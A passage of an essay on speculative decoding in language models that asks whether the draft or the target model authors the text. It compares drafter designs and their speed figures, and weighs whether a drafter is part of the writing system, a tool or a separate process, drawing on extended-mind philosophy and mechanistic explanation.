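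Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer, "Your refund will arrive on Friday." The animator is whatever delivers the sentence, such as the server and the customer's phone. The principal is the bank. If the refund is late, the customer will complain to the bank, and it won't matter to either of them whether the draft or the target supplied "Friday". Only the role of author is in dispute between the two models. (Whether a model could also be a principal depends on whether it believes anything.)

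The argument from equal distributions is much stronger when applied to principals. A bank that deploys a chatbot commits itself to replies that nobody has seen yet. It can judge them only as a group, for instance by how often they are wrong or rude. With an exact rule, adding a draft model changes none of these rates. If the bank was already willing to stand behind the target's replies, the draft model gives it no new reason to refuse. So step 2 is roughly true if authorship means being answerable for the words, and false if it means having produced or chosen them.

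Goffman's author selects both sentiments and words, but these two choices can also be separated. If the target gives "stairs" 40% and "ladder" 30%, the keeper is going up either way, so the target's probabilities largely determine what the sentence conveys, while the draft helps determine its wording. This separation fails in the bank's case, because the choice between "Friday" and "Monday" is the whole content of the promise.

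In conversation, people can show whose words they are using. Gill (2023), in *Footing*, describes a patient who tells her doctor that her children keep asking whether she has been tested for AIDS. She raises the subject while presenting the worry as theirs. A speculatively decoded reply contains no such signals. The reader takes all of it as coming from one speaker and cannot tell from the text that "stairs" and "light" had different origins.

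Dennett would not expect a more precise answer than this. He denies that authors are a natural kind with a definite boundary, and points out that people have long managed with conventions, such as those for distinguishing works by Rubens, by his studio and by his students. Crediting the whole text to the target model could be another such convention. It would be convenient, and readers would know whose typical behaviour to expect, though not how the words were produced.

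### The objection that neither model decides

The draft and target models only compute probabilities. The sampler draws the random numbers, keeps "stairs" and rejects "the". One could object that the question of which model produces the tokens is empty, because neither model chooses them.

If this objection succeeds, it also succeeds against ordinary decoding. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) notes that sampling in ordinary decoding is also a separate step after the call to the model. So the objection may be a reason to doubt that language models write anything, but not to think that adding a draft changes who the author is. It is also very weak against greedy decoding, where the sampler only finds the most probable token.

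Most people never notice the problem because they use the name of the model loosely. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) points out that "large language model" has come to refer both to the generative model and to the system in which it is embedded. In the second sense, the sampler is part of what wrote the text, which answers the objection well enough when the target model runs alone. In speculative decoding, one sampler works with both the draft and target models, so counting it as part of the system doesn't show which model to credit with the tokens it picks.

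A related worry is that the final step is random. Dennett says it would be "insane" to want a coin flip to intervene after someone has deliberated and found the best option, and sampling does come last when a model produces a token. But he also describes a harmless kind of chance. If some random factor determines which of several hundred identical cans of tomato soup a shopper picks up, the shopper still chose to buy tomato soup.

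A random draw between "stairs" and "ladder" is similar to the soup-can case, unlike a draw between "guilty" and "innocent". If p is evenly split at a point like the latter, the target's probabilities do not settle what the text says, which limits how far the target can be called the author. The same limit applies when the target runs alone, and exact verification does not change the odds at that point.

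### Accepted, replaced and discarded tokens

In the round that began with "The keeper climbed the", the draft model proposed "stairs to the top of", and the round added "stairs", "to" and "light" to the text. The table shows which model each ground supports. The two Frankfurt articles have separate rows because they support different answers.

| Ground | Accepted: "stairs" | Replacement: "light" | Discarded: "top" |
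|---|---|---|---|
| Origination | Draft | Mainly the target | Draft |
| Guidance (the coasting driver) | Target | Target | Neither |
| The unused intervener (Black and Jones) | Draft | Target | Draft, with no result |
| Selection | Target, but only slightly if the draft is good | Target | Neither |

The grounds for attributing a token to one model or the other seriously conflict only when the target model accepts a token that the draft model proposed. The draft model generated the token and would have done so without the check, but the target model's probabilities could have led to its rejection. The case for attributing the token to the target model is strongest with greedy decoding, because no other token could have been accepted. The case for the draft model is stronger with sampling, because a different draft model might have led to a different token in that position.

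The target model is the best candidate for the producer of the replacement token on every ground, though the draft model still influences that token because the residual distribution depends on q. The extra token sampled after all the drafted tokens are accepted doesn't depend on q in this way.

The sampler tested and rejected "the", but it never tested "top" and "of", so they were neither selected nor rejected. The draft model produced them, as a speechwriter produces a page that the minister never sees, and there is no case for crediting them to the target model.

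## How separate the draft is from the large model

The drafts in the examples so far (a random typist, a table of word pairs and a small language model) all ran independently of the target. Many current systems instead draft with a network that uses the target's intermediate results, with extra layers on top of the target, or with the target itself, leaving out part of its computation.

A language model's embedding table turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vectors in turn, and an output layer turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. Engineers call the vectors between layers hidden states. A drafter can share weights with the target, use the target's hidden states, or learn from the target during training. These links affect whether the drafter could generate text without the target.

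### Copied and stored text

Prompt lookup, the drafter that copies whatever followed a repeated phrase in the earlier text, is the simplest design. *SuffixDecoding* (Oliaro, Jia and colleagues, 2024) also searches the system's replies to earlier requests. The program keeps one index for the current prompt and reply and another for the earlier replies. If "customer" is followed by "_id" 30 times and by "_name" 10 times in the stored text, the program estimates their probabilities at 75% and 25%. It multiplies these estimates along each possible continuation to decide which ones to propose. It drafts more tokens when a longer passage matches, and none when nothing matches.

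Drafting a token this way takes about 20 microseconds on an ordinary processor, and a large server can store roughly a month of generated text. A phrase in one person's reply may therefore come from an earlier reply to someone else. The index has no access to the target's weights or hidden states, but it may draw many of its proposals from text the target helped write.

Whether lookup is exact depends on the check that the program uses, and papers disagree about it. Oliaro and colleagues state that their method preserves the target's distribution. Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, call it approximate, because the proposals come without probabilities q and the check accepts only the target's top token. That check is exact for greedy decoding, but with sampling it would make top tokens too common. However, q is easy to supply. For a single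 proposed token, q(x) is 1, as with SGLang's one fixed candidate. With several branches, the sampler can draw from p and follow the branch that matches, if there is one.

### Small models with their own weights

The usual independent draft is a smaller model from the target's own series. It has its own weights and KV cache, can answer a prompt without the target, and needs no special training for drafting. But models in a series share a tokenizer and training texts and go through similar training, so they tend to make similar predictions, as Xia and colleagues point out. Leviathan and colleagues calculated that LaMDA, a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model, would accept 57% of the proposals sampled from a 100-million-parameter version and 74% of those from an 8-billion-parameter version.

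Developers can increase the agreement through distillation, which trains the small model to imitate the target's probabilities. Zimmer, Gritta and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Attentions for Speculative Decoding*, built such a draft for Llama 3 8B as a comparison for their own design, and labelled it "Independent". It uses none of the target's hidden states, but 1.05 billion of its 1.3 billion parameters, about four fifths, are the target's own embedding table and output layer, which the researchers left unchanged.

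### Drafters that use the target's hidden states

The EAGLE drafters start from what the target has already computed. In the original version, the drafter takes the target's last hidden states, predicts the next one, and passes its prediction through the target's output layer to get probabilities.

*EAGLE-3* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) changed the drafter's inputs. Suppose the target has processed "The keeper climbed the" and the sampler has picked "stairs". For each processed token, the program saves hidden states from a low, a middle and a high layer of the target, joins them and compresses them into a single vector. The target hasn't processed "stairs" yet, so the program supplies only that token's embedding. The drafter, a single transformer layer with some connecting layers, uses these inputs to compute a new vector and then the probabilities for the next token, perhaps "to".

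To draft another token, the drafter uses its own vector from the previous step in place of the target's hidden states for "stairs", which it would ideally have. Longer drafts depend more on the drafter's own estimates, so Li and colleagues also feed the drafter its own outputs during training. They train it on replies that the target generated and leave the target's weights unchanged.

EAGLE-3 uses lower layers because the last hidden state is closely tied to the probabilities for the next token, while the drafter has to predict the one after that. Zimmer and colleagues make a more general criticism, that what the target does next depends on the keys and values in all of its layers and the last hidden state captures only part of this. Their drafter therefore combines the keys and values from every layer. In some versions it also predicts a hidden state one or three layers below the top and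 runs the target's own last layers on it, so part of the target is used in drafting.

DFlash, the type of drafter that Wu and colleagues train, feeds hidden states from a few of the target's layers into every layer of a small network. That network predicts a block of upcoming tokens in one pass, so its prediction at each position doesn't depend on which tokens the sampler picks earlier in the block.

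In all these designs, hidden states pass from the target to the drafter, but only proposed tokens (with their probabilities) pass back.

A drafter can use the target's hidden states even when the two models run in different cities. Zimmer and colleagues ran their drafter on a computer about 300 kilometres from the target's server and sent the hidden states over a simulated mobile connection. On a 5G connection, the pair produced 34 tokens per second, about the same as the target running alone on one machine, while the distilled draft of the same size reached 18.

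### Cutting the connection

The researchers used the same set-up to test whether a drafter can write alone. They disconnected the server partway through answers to the programming test HumanEval and let the drafter finish. With the server connected throughout, the system solved 45.9% of the problems.

When the connection failed after one token, the distilled draft solved no problems. EAGLE-2 solved none in one version and 1.2% in another, and Zimmer and colleagues' own drafters solved 2.5% to 3.1%. When the connection failed after 50 tokens, 27.3% of the unfinished answers would already have passed, and the drafters raised this to at most 31.7%.

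All of these drafters can continue a text without the target, but they can rarely write a working program. The ones that use hidden states did slightly better, perhaps because they still had the target's vectors for the prompt. A larger independent model would do much better, and T5-small or an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA is usable on its own.

### Extra prediction heads

Medusa replaces the separate draft network with extra output layers, called heads. The target's ordinary output layer predicts the next token from the last hidden state. The extra heads predict the tokens after that from the same hidden state, so they have no input without the target. Each head makes its prediction without access to the others' proposals, so after "The keeper climbed the", one head might propose "ladder" while the next proposes a word that fits only after "stairs".

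(The heads can work with an exact check as well as with typical acceptance.)

Developers can add heads to a finished model or train them along with it, as was done for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues write that EAGLE inspired the multi-token prediction used in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, which in turn gave them ideas for EAGLE-3. Cohen and Ramanovich (2026) write in *Accelerating Gemini Nano models on Pixel with frozen Multi-Token Prediction* that training the heads together with the main model is common practice, and that Google did so for Gemma 4.

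Training the draft and the target together can change the target as well, because learning to predict several tokens ahead can influence the weights they share. The proof of exactness doesn't cover this change, because it compares the assisted text with what the finished target would write alone, and the target's distribution p already includes any effect of the joint training. Removing the heads afterwards would leave p unchanged, so it would not recover the model that training without heads would have produced.

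Google avoided this with Gemini Nano, which runs on its Pixel phones. Cohen and Ramanovich describe how they kept the finished model's weights fixed and trained only a small added head, which uses the model's final hidden states and KV cache. Removing this draft head therefore gives back the original model.

### Drafters that share the target's KV cache

An ordinary draft model must process the prompt itself and store its own keys and values. A drafter that uses the target's KV cache avoids both because it works from the target's record of the conversation.

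Google's *Gemma 4 Multi-Token Prediction (MTP) using Hugging Face Transformers* describes the drafters for the Gemma 4 models as four-layer models that users load separately from the target. Google's *Speed-up Gemma 4 with Multi-Token Prediction* calls the draft model "not independent" because it shares the target's embedding table and builds on the target's last hidden states. In vLLM's source code, every attention layer in the drafter also uses the target's KV cache, taking its keys and values from a late target layer with the same type of attention. The drafter does have its own output layer, because its vectors are much shorter than the target's (256 numbers in one example, compared with 1,536).

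A Gemma 4 drafter therefore comes in its own file, with its own name, and could not write a sentence without the target.

*Orthrus* (Nguyen, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) puts the drafter inside the target's layers. A model draws on earlier tokens through attention, which uses weights to compute queries, keys and values. Orthrus adds a second set of these weights to every layer. The researchers start with copies of the target's weights and train only the copies. The new weights make up about 16% of the model.

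To draft, the program runs the network with the new attention weights on a block of 32 positions. The first position holds the latest token, the other 31 are blank, and one pass fills in all 31. To check the draft, the program runs the network again with the original attention weights. Both passes use the same KV cache, which keeps only the vectors that the original weights computed for accepted tokens. Training adjusts the new weights to reproduce the probabilities that the original weights give on text the target model generated.

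The paper states that Orthrus is exact, but it describes drawing the replacement for a rejected token directly from the target's probabilities. This is correct for greedy decoding, but sampling requires drawing from the residual distribution. Valluri and colleagues note that skipping the residual distribution is widespread in practice. A draft built into the target's own layers can therefore still be inexact if the sampler draws replacements from the wrong distribution.

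### The target as its own draft

Some systems have no separate weights for drafting. According to Xia and colleagues, Draft & Verify skips some of the target's middle layers to draft quickly, then runs all the layers to verify. LayerSkip drafts by stopping early and predicting from a lower layer, and its developers train the intermediate layers to make these predictions usable. Valluri and colleagues list other ways to draft with the target using fewer resources, such as storing the KV cache with fewer bits per number or attending to only a small part of it.

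Here p and q come from the same weights. A target with some layers skipped can in principle generate a whole text, as an independent model can, though the text will be worse than the full model's.

Valluri and colleagues go further and use the complete target model both to draft and to check. Their method is for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Suppose the model will reason for 4,000 tokens. After 3,000, the program duplicates the request. It gives the copy a marker that ends its reasoning, so the copy begins to answer while the original continues to reason. When the original finishes reasoning, the program checks the copy's answer against the same model's probabilities after all 4,000 tokens. So q is the model's distribution after part of the reasoning, and p is its distribution after all of it.

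The two requests share the stored computation for the prompt and the first 3,000 tokens, then diverge. If the check rejects a token early in the copy's answer, a suffix lookup can still recover later passages from that answer. On coding and long-form writing tasks with models such as Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, the method reduced total time by up to 24.1%. It saves time by drafting while the reasoning continues, but uses more computation overall.

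### The designs side by side

| Source of the draft | Weights shared with the target | Use of the target's internal state | Link in training | Could it write alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup in the prompt or stored replies | None | None | None, though the stored text may be the target's | No, it can only repeat |
| Small model from the same series | None | None | Similar data and methods | Yes |
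| Distilled small model | None, or the embedding table and output layer | None | Learns to imitate the target | Yes, though sometimes very badly |
| EAGLE, Mixture of Attentions | Embedding table and output layer, sometimes the last layers | Hidden states or KV cache | Learns from a fixed target | It can continue a text, badly |
| Medusa heads | All the layers below the heads | Last hidden state | Learns from the target | No |
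| Multi-token prediction (DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 4) | Usually the embedding table | Last hidden state, and in Gemma 4 the KV cache | Usually learns together with the target | No |
| Orthrus | Everything except the new attention weights | KV cache | Learns from a fixed target | No |
| Target with layers skipped (Draft & Verify, LayerSkip) | All it uses | It is part of the target's own computation | LayerSkip trains the target itself to draft | Yes, in a weakened form |
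| Target after partial reasoning | All | Cached prompt and partial reasoning | It is the target | Yes |

The rows run roughly from the most separate drafter to the least, but not every column follows that order. The drafters near the top and at the bottom can generate text alone, since a small independent model and the target each have everything they need. Those in the middle can't, because they depend on the target and are not complete copies of it.

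### What closer integration buys

Using the target's internal state generally makes drafting faster. Cohen and Ramanovich report that on Pixel 9 phones, the added head made generation at least 50% faster than separate drafters of similar size, depending on the task, and saved 130 megabytes of memory. These are Google's figures for its own product, but the comparison is fairly close because the drafters are about the same size.

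Zimmer and colleagues compared three drafters that each had 1.3 billion parameters and drafted for the same target model, so their tests help show where the speed comes from.

- The distilled "Independent" draft made generation 1.23 times as fast, with 3.51 accepted tokens per round.
- EAGLE-2 reached 1.78 times, with 3.60 accepted tokens.
- Mixture of Attentions reached 1.95 times, with 4.22.

EAGLE-2 was much faster than the distilled draft, even though the target accepted almost the same number of tokens from each. This was mostly because each round took longer with the distilled draft, by about 40% according to these figures. Only the third design clearly improved the guesses. Drafting with three of the target's own layers raised the number of accepted tokens further, to 4.79, but the extra work reduced the speedup to 1.79.

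With Qwen3-8B as the target, Orthrus averaged 11.7 accepted draft tokens per round on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 7.9 for DFlash and 3.5 for EAGLE-3. Each round also adds one token from the target, so Orthrus's drafting weights produced about 92% of its text. The three drafters differ in much more than how they use the cache, so these figures don't isolate the effect of sharing it.

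A more separate draft sometimes gives a larger speedup. Oliaro and colleagues tested a system of AI agents that writes database queries, where replies often repeat the same structures. Their lookup made generation 5.3 times as fast, compared with 1.9 times for EAGLE-3. EAGLE-3 was faster on ordinary, varied prompts. Li and colleagues found a similar exception with the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model. Averaged over five tasks, prompt lookup made it 1.74 times as fast, a separate small model 1.92 times and Medusa 2.12 times. But on news summaries, which reuse much of the article's wording, prompt lookup was the fastest of the three at 2.42 times.

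Integrating the drafter with the large model does not guarantee a speedup. Google warns that the drafter for one Gemma 4 model may not help on some hardware when the model serves one user at a time. That model is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, so checking several tokens at once can require loading more weights from memory.

### One proof for every design

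The proof holds for any q, so the source of q doesn't matter. Suppose a draft gives "stairs" a probability of 0.5 and proposes it. That 0.5 could come from counts in stored text, from a small model or from the lower half of the target's layers. If the rest of q and the random numbers are the same, the sampler makes the same decision and the same word goes into the text.

Oliaro and colleagues' hybrid system can switch between sources of draft tokens within a single reply. In each round, it first looks for a match in stored text and estimates how many tokens the target would accept. If the estimate is too low, it instead uses EAGLE-3, a network that uses the target's hidden states. One sentence might therefore begin with tokens from an index of old replies and continue with tokens from EAGLE-3. If the check is exact, the sentence is as probable as it would be from the target alone.

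This makes it hard to use exactness to decide whether the draft is part of the system. If an exact match with p were enough to make the draft part of it, an index of old replies and the random typist would be part of it too. If a draft were outside the system whenever removing it left p unchanged, the target's own layers would be outside the target whenever they were drafting.

The facts in the table are a more promising basis for a decision, but they can support different conclusions about the same draft. The Gemma 4 drafter is a separate file, but it depends on the target's memory of the conversation. The copy that answers after partial reasoning has all the target's weights, but it runs as a separate request and may reach a different answer.

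## Part of the system, tool or separate process

Philosophers have long debated whether something outside a person's head, such as a notebook or a slide rule, can be part of that person's mind. Their tests also help identify which facts about a draft matter, though the philosophers did not apply them to speculative decoding themselves.

### What each option would mean

Let the writing system be whatever turns a user's prompt into a reply. It includes at least the target model and the sampler.

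The draft model is part of the system that writes the text if drafting is a step in the writing, as recalling a word is when a person writes, rather than just an outside influence on it, as street noise is for a novelist.

The draft model is a tool if and only if it lies outside the system that writes the text and something in that system uses it, as a writer uses a dictionary.

The draft model is a separate process if it has its own task, which it could complete without the target model, and the two models only exchange material. A draft model that needs the target's hidden states to run does not meet these conditions.

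If the draft model is a tool, its user is the serving program, or the company that operates it, and not the target model. A language model can use a calculator by writing out a request for one, but the target model never requests a draft. The serving program runs the draft model first and then runs the target over the proposed tokens, much as it runs the target over the user's prompt.

### The parity principle

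In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. According to their parity principle, a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call it that had it happened inside the head.

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Turning it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so they see no good reason to treat the button differently.

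Like the button, a draft model is used because it is faster. An internal version of it already exists, since LayerSkip drafts with the target's own lower layers. It would be odd to say that those layers stop being part of the target whenever they draft. If a separate small model produces the same proposals for the same check, the parity principle suggests that it is part of the system too.

Krickel reports in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists’ Mutual Manipulability Criterion* that critics complain the principle describes what things do too coarsely. This is a difficulty for drafts, because the principle doesn't specify which description of their job to use. An index of old replies does the same job as the target's lower layers if the job is "proposing likely next tokens", but not if it is "transforming vectors that represent the text".

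### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers then turn from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she recalled it.

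They list four features that make Otto's case clear, though they doubt that the fourth is necessary.

| Feature of Otto's case | A draft with an exact check |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant | Usually similar, since the program drafts in most rounds |
| He can get the information without difficulty | Similar, since drafting is fast |
| He automatically endorses what he finds | Different, since the sampler tests each proposal before keeping it |
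| He consciously endorsed the information in the past | Loosely similar only for an index of earlier replies, whose text has passed a check before |

The difference in the third row remains even when the acceptance rate is high. In a later version of the conditions, Clark writes that the information should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny. An exact decoder tests each proposal before adding it to the text, even if it keeps 80% of those it tests.

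A draft with a lenient check is closer to Otto's notebook. At a lenience of 0.5, the sampler in the three-token example keeps every proposal from the original draft, which is close to automatic endorsement. By this condition, the more lenient the check, the stronger the case for counting the draft as part of the system, and the case would be stronger still if the engineers removed the target.

But Otto's conditions are about beliefs, and a drafted token is more like a suggestion. Clark and Chalmers's Scrabble example fits better. A player moves the tiles around on the tray to find words, and Clark and Chalmers say that this rearranging "is part of *thought*". The player presumably rejects most of the arrangements. So a process that produces suggestions can be part of someone's thinking even if they check every suggestion and discard many. Failing the endorsement condition therefore counts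 against treating a draft as a store of the system's beliefs, but not against treating drafting as a step in the system's writing.

### The objection that coupling is not enough

Adams and Aizawa argue in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* that a close causal connection between two things doesn't make one part of the other. For example, the nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. Adams and Aizawa use the term "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that one thing is part of another because the two are coupled. The paper opens with a joke about this mistake, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician.

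This fallacy would be easy to commit with drafts. A draft and a target may exchange tokens a hundred times during one reply, and each continues from text that the other helped produce. This shows only that they are coupled, as the nerve and the muscle are.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that coupling was never supposed to make the pencil think. A single nerve cell in the visual system doesn't think either, but it is still part of an animal that does. He agrees that not every kind of coupling makes a thing part of a cognitive system. The issue, he writes, is what makes for "incorporation into a single cognitive system rather than simple use". The part and tool options differ in the same way.

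Adams and Aizawa would look instead at the thing's own properties. In their view, thinking involves particular kinds of causal process, and representations whose meaning doesn't come from social convention. Otto's notebook and an index of old replies both fail this test, because the words in them get their meaning from convention. Clark disagrees about such cases. He imagines Martians whose brains store exact images of pages they have seen, and thinks we would count the images as part of their memory even though the writing on the pages gets its meaning from convention.

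A neural draft model is harder to exclude by this test. T5-small works in the same way as T5-XXL, so if the larger model's vectors have meaning of their own, the smaller model's probably do too. Perhaps neither model passes, but then the test gives no reason to treat them differently.

Even if both models pass Adams and Aizawa's test, they aren't necessarily one system. Two people working at the same desk both think, but neither is part of the other. Clark points out that once something is the right kind of thing to be part of a system, only some form of coupling seems able to settle which system it belongs to. Adams and Aizawa's objection therefore defeats the argument that coupling alone is enough, but their test can't replace coupling.

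### Narrow and wide connections

One proposal about the right kind of coupling, from the philosopher John Haugeland, is to draw the boundary of a system where little information passes. A component behind such a narrow connection should also be replaceable by anything that behaves the same way, as one resistor in a circuit can replace another. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) describes and criticises this view.

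By this standard an independent draft model is outside the target. It receives only the text so far from the target's side, which is about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000. It is easier to replace than a resistor, because with an exact check the new draft model can behave quite differently without changing the distribution of the text. A drafter that uses the target's hidden states has a much wider connection, with over a thousand numbers per token, and an engineer can't simply attach it to another target.

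Kaplan argues that a wide connection doesn't establish that two things form one system. Networked computers can exchange as much data as a task requires and still be distinct machines that someone could unplug. A toaster depends strongly on electric current, but the generator that supplies it is not part of the toasting mechanism. So a narrow connection is some evidence that a draft is outside the target, but a wide one doesn't settle whether the draft is part of it.

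### Changing the draft and changing the reply

Kaplan prefers a test that avoids the dispute about what thinking is. The test, called mutual manipulability, comes from the philosopher Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007). Something counts as a component in the mechanism for a phenomenon if it is part of whatever shows the phenomenon, some change to it changes the phenomenon, and some change to the phenomenon changes it.

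Kaplan illustrates this with research on touch. When experimenters applied a vibration to a monkey's skin, certain nerve cells in the brain fired in time with it. In a later study, monkeys compared the frequencies of two vibrations, and the experimenters replaced one with electrical stimulation of those cells. The monkeys did the task just as well. The task and the cells affect each other, which is good evidence that the cells are components in the mechanism for telling vibrations apart.

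Critics objected that nobody can change a whole to see the effect on its parts, because changing the whole already involves changing some part. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, therefore restate the test as three experiments on a process with a start and an end. Their example is a roundworm that backs away when someone taps its head.

- Tap the worm while blocking a certain nerve cell, and see whether its movement changes.
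- Stimulate the cell, and see whether the worm backs away.
- Tap the worm, and see whether the cell fires as it backs away.

The activity the experimenter blocks or stimulates must also match, in kind and size, the activity the tap produces. If all these conditions hold, the cell is a component.

Craver and colleagues stress that a mechanism is always a mechanism for doing something. A worm has a mechanism for backing away from a tap, but there is no such thing as the mechanism of the worm. So we have to say which phenomenon we mean before we can say whether the draft is a component.

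Suppose it is the speed of the reply. If an engineer switches off a good draft, the reply takes longer, and if the draft proposes better tokens, the reply finishes sooner. When a prompt arrives, the draft starts to run. The draft passes all three experiments. (Because of the matching condition, it wouldn't help to feed in a perfect copy of the coming reply, since no ordinary draft gets that far.)

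With other phenomena the results are different.

| Phenomenon | Does changing the draft change it? | Does the draft's activity depend on the prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to finish the reply | Yes | Yes | Component |
| The particular words, with speculative sampling | Often | Yes | Component |
| The particular words, with greedy matching or shared noise | No | Yes | Mixed |
| The distribution of possible replies, with an exact check | No | Yes | Mixed |
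| The distribution of possible replies, with a lenient check | Usually | Yes | Component |

The second and fourth rows describe the same program running the same draft. In the usual statement of the test, which Krickel quotes, a change to a component counts if it changes the phenomenon "or its probability distribution". The quoted phrase covers components that only make an outcome more or less likely. A draft under speculative sampling can instead change the outcome in a particular case without changing the probability of any outcome.

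### What a mixed result means

The mixed results matter most, because anyone who says the text is the target's own is probably thinking of the text's distribution. Philosophers disagree about what to conclude from such results. Craver wrote in 2007 that a part is irrelevant if manipulation fails in both directions, and he and his colleagues say that success in only one direction leaves the matter undecided. A random typist comes closer to failing in both directions, since the prompt doesn't affect what it proposes, although a prompt's arrival still starts it typing.

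Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, point out that Craver's own practice is stricter, since he treats one failure as enough to exclude something from a mechanism. Blood flow increases in parts of the brain that are active during a task, but Craver excludes the increase from the mechanism because preventing it would not stop the person from doing the task. If we apply the same standard to the distribution of replies, drafting is what Craver calls a sterile effect, something that happens whenever the system works but makes no difference to the phenomenon.

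Baumgartner and Casini also complain that the three-experiment version can't show that anything is *not* a component. Craver and colleagues accept that it is only a sufficient condition, because removing a component may have no effect. If a surgeon removes one of a person's two kidneys, the other usually keeps the blood's concentration steady, even though both kidneys were components.

With an exact check, the draft seems to help carry out the writing without being part of what fixes the probabilities of the text. Removing the draft leaves the distribution unchanged, but that doesn't prove the draft did nothing, because the target and the sampler take over its share of the work. The better evidence is what happens when the draft is bad. The check completely cancels a bad draft's effect on the distribution, whereas a kidney that released the wrong amount of salt would affect the blood.

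### Parts that only affect speed

Kaplan uses the test to argue that a person's eye movements can be part of remembering. In the study he relies on, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept glancing back at the original instead of memorising it, and they took much longer when they had to fix their gaze on one spot. If this difference in speed is enough to count eye movements as part of remembering, a difference in speed should also be enough to count drafts as part of generating text.

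Krickel objects that the test is too permissive. The copiers' arm movements also pass, because holding their arms still would disrupt the copying and a new pattern would change how their arms move. Yet nobody concludes that people remember with their arms, which are components of the copying behaviour but not of the thinking involved.

A cooling fan raises the same difficulty for language models. A chip slows down when it gets too hot, so a better fan can make replies arrive sooner, and a long reply can make the fan spin faster. If the phenomenon being explained is speed, the fan is a component, just as the draft model is, although the draft model, unlike the fan, supplies tokens that enter the text. It is therefore easy to show that a draft model is part of the machinery that writes quickly, but this does little to establish whether it is part of whatever in that machinery might be thinking.

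### One speaker with two processes

Human speech also involves producing words and checking them. In *Speaking* (1989), the psychologist Willem Levelt describes how one set of processes turns a message into words and a monitor inspects the result. The monitor uses the same system the person uses to understand other people, and it can catch a mistake before the word is spoken. Someone who means "horizontal" might begin to say "vertical", get as far as "v–", and correct it too quickly to have heard the wrong word first.

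Nobody concludes that a person's speech producer and the monitor that checks it are two speakers. Checking alone can't make them one speaker, because a listener uses the same kind of system to notice a friend's slip and doesn't become part of the friend. Likewise, a verification pass can't by itself make the draft and target models one system, because the target processes drafted tokens much as it processes anything else in its input. If the producer and the monitor belong to one speaker, it must be because of something else they share.

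The drafter for Gemma 4 uses the target's KV cache, so the two models come close to sharing a memory of the conversation. An independent draft model keeps its own KV cache of the same text, much as two people in a conversation each have their own memory of it.

The abilities to speak and to understand also develop together, since children learn both over the same years. Prediction heads develop together with the target model in a similar way when developers train them jointly. This is only partly true of a distilled draft model, which learns from the target while the target learns nothing from it.

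In Levelt's account, both processes also serve one goal, the message the speaker wants to convey. Language models may have no such message. The nearest equivalent might be the target model's hidden states, which can carry some information about where the text is going. EAGLE drafters receive these states, but T5-small receives only the words so far. T5-small was also trained to predict text in general, whereas a distilled draft model was trained to agree with its target.

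Control, by contrast, hardly varies between designs. After a rejection, every speculative decoder starts again from the rejected token, much as a speaker who notices a slip stops and starts again from the mistake. This is a good reason to treat the draft and target models as working within one system, but the serving program is in control, not the target.

The comparison is limited for every draft, because a rejected token may be the one with the highest probability under the target model, as A is in the three-token example. Levelt's monitor compares the words with what the speaker meant, so a word that fails is usually a mistake.

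### The best case for each option

The best argument that a draft can be part of the system is an analogy with branch prediction, the processor technique that inspired Leviathan and colleagues. A processor checks every guess its branch predictor makes, and programs would give the same results without the predictor, only more slowly. Engineers still consider the predictor part of the processor. A draft could likewise be part of a larger system, even though its guesses are checked and don't change the output.

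This argument fits Medusa heads, multi-token prediction, Orthrus and drafting with skipped layers. Their only task is to help the target, and they use its weights or internal state. Zimmer and colleagues divide drafters into "independent" and "self-drafting" ones, and count EAGLE as self-drafting even though it has a trained layer of its own. But a drafting head might be part of the writing machinery without being part of an AI subject, as a branch predictor is part of the machine that runs a program but not part of the program.

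Prompt lookup, stored replies and tables of word pairs can be classed as tools, because they have no connection to the target's internal state and an operator can freely swap them for whichever is fastest. An ordinary small model that a company installs only for drafting also fits this category. The main weakness of this classification is still that the target doesn't use the draft the way a Tetris player uses a button, since the player decides when to press it and the target has no influence over whether a draft runs. If "the AI" means the target alone, the draft can be called the company's tool, but not the AI's.

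The best example of a drafter as a separate process is one on someone's phone that works with a large model on a server and continues alone when the connection fails. It then has its own task of answering the user, although the drafters that Zimmer and colleagues tested did this badly. Their terminology also fits the idea of a separate process. They say that earlier drafters suffer from "partial observability", a term from the study of agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. This treats the drafter as an agent that observes the target's internal state.

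When a copy of a reasoning model starts to answer while the original is still reasoning, the copy has all the original's weights but could finish its answer without the original. So a draft can share the target's weights and still be a separate process.

Something that can work alone can still be part of a larger system. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one partner's memory couldn't hold some of the other's beliefs in an unusually interdependent couple. What a draft model is doing at the time matters more. For example, T5-small would be a separate process if a company had it answer users on its own in the morning, and a tool if the company used the same file in the afternoon only to speed up T5-XXL.

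## What accounts of the AI subject say about the draft

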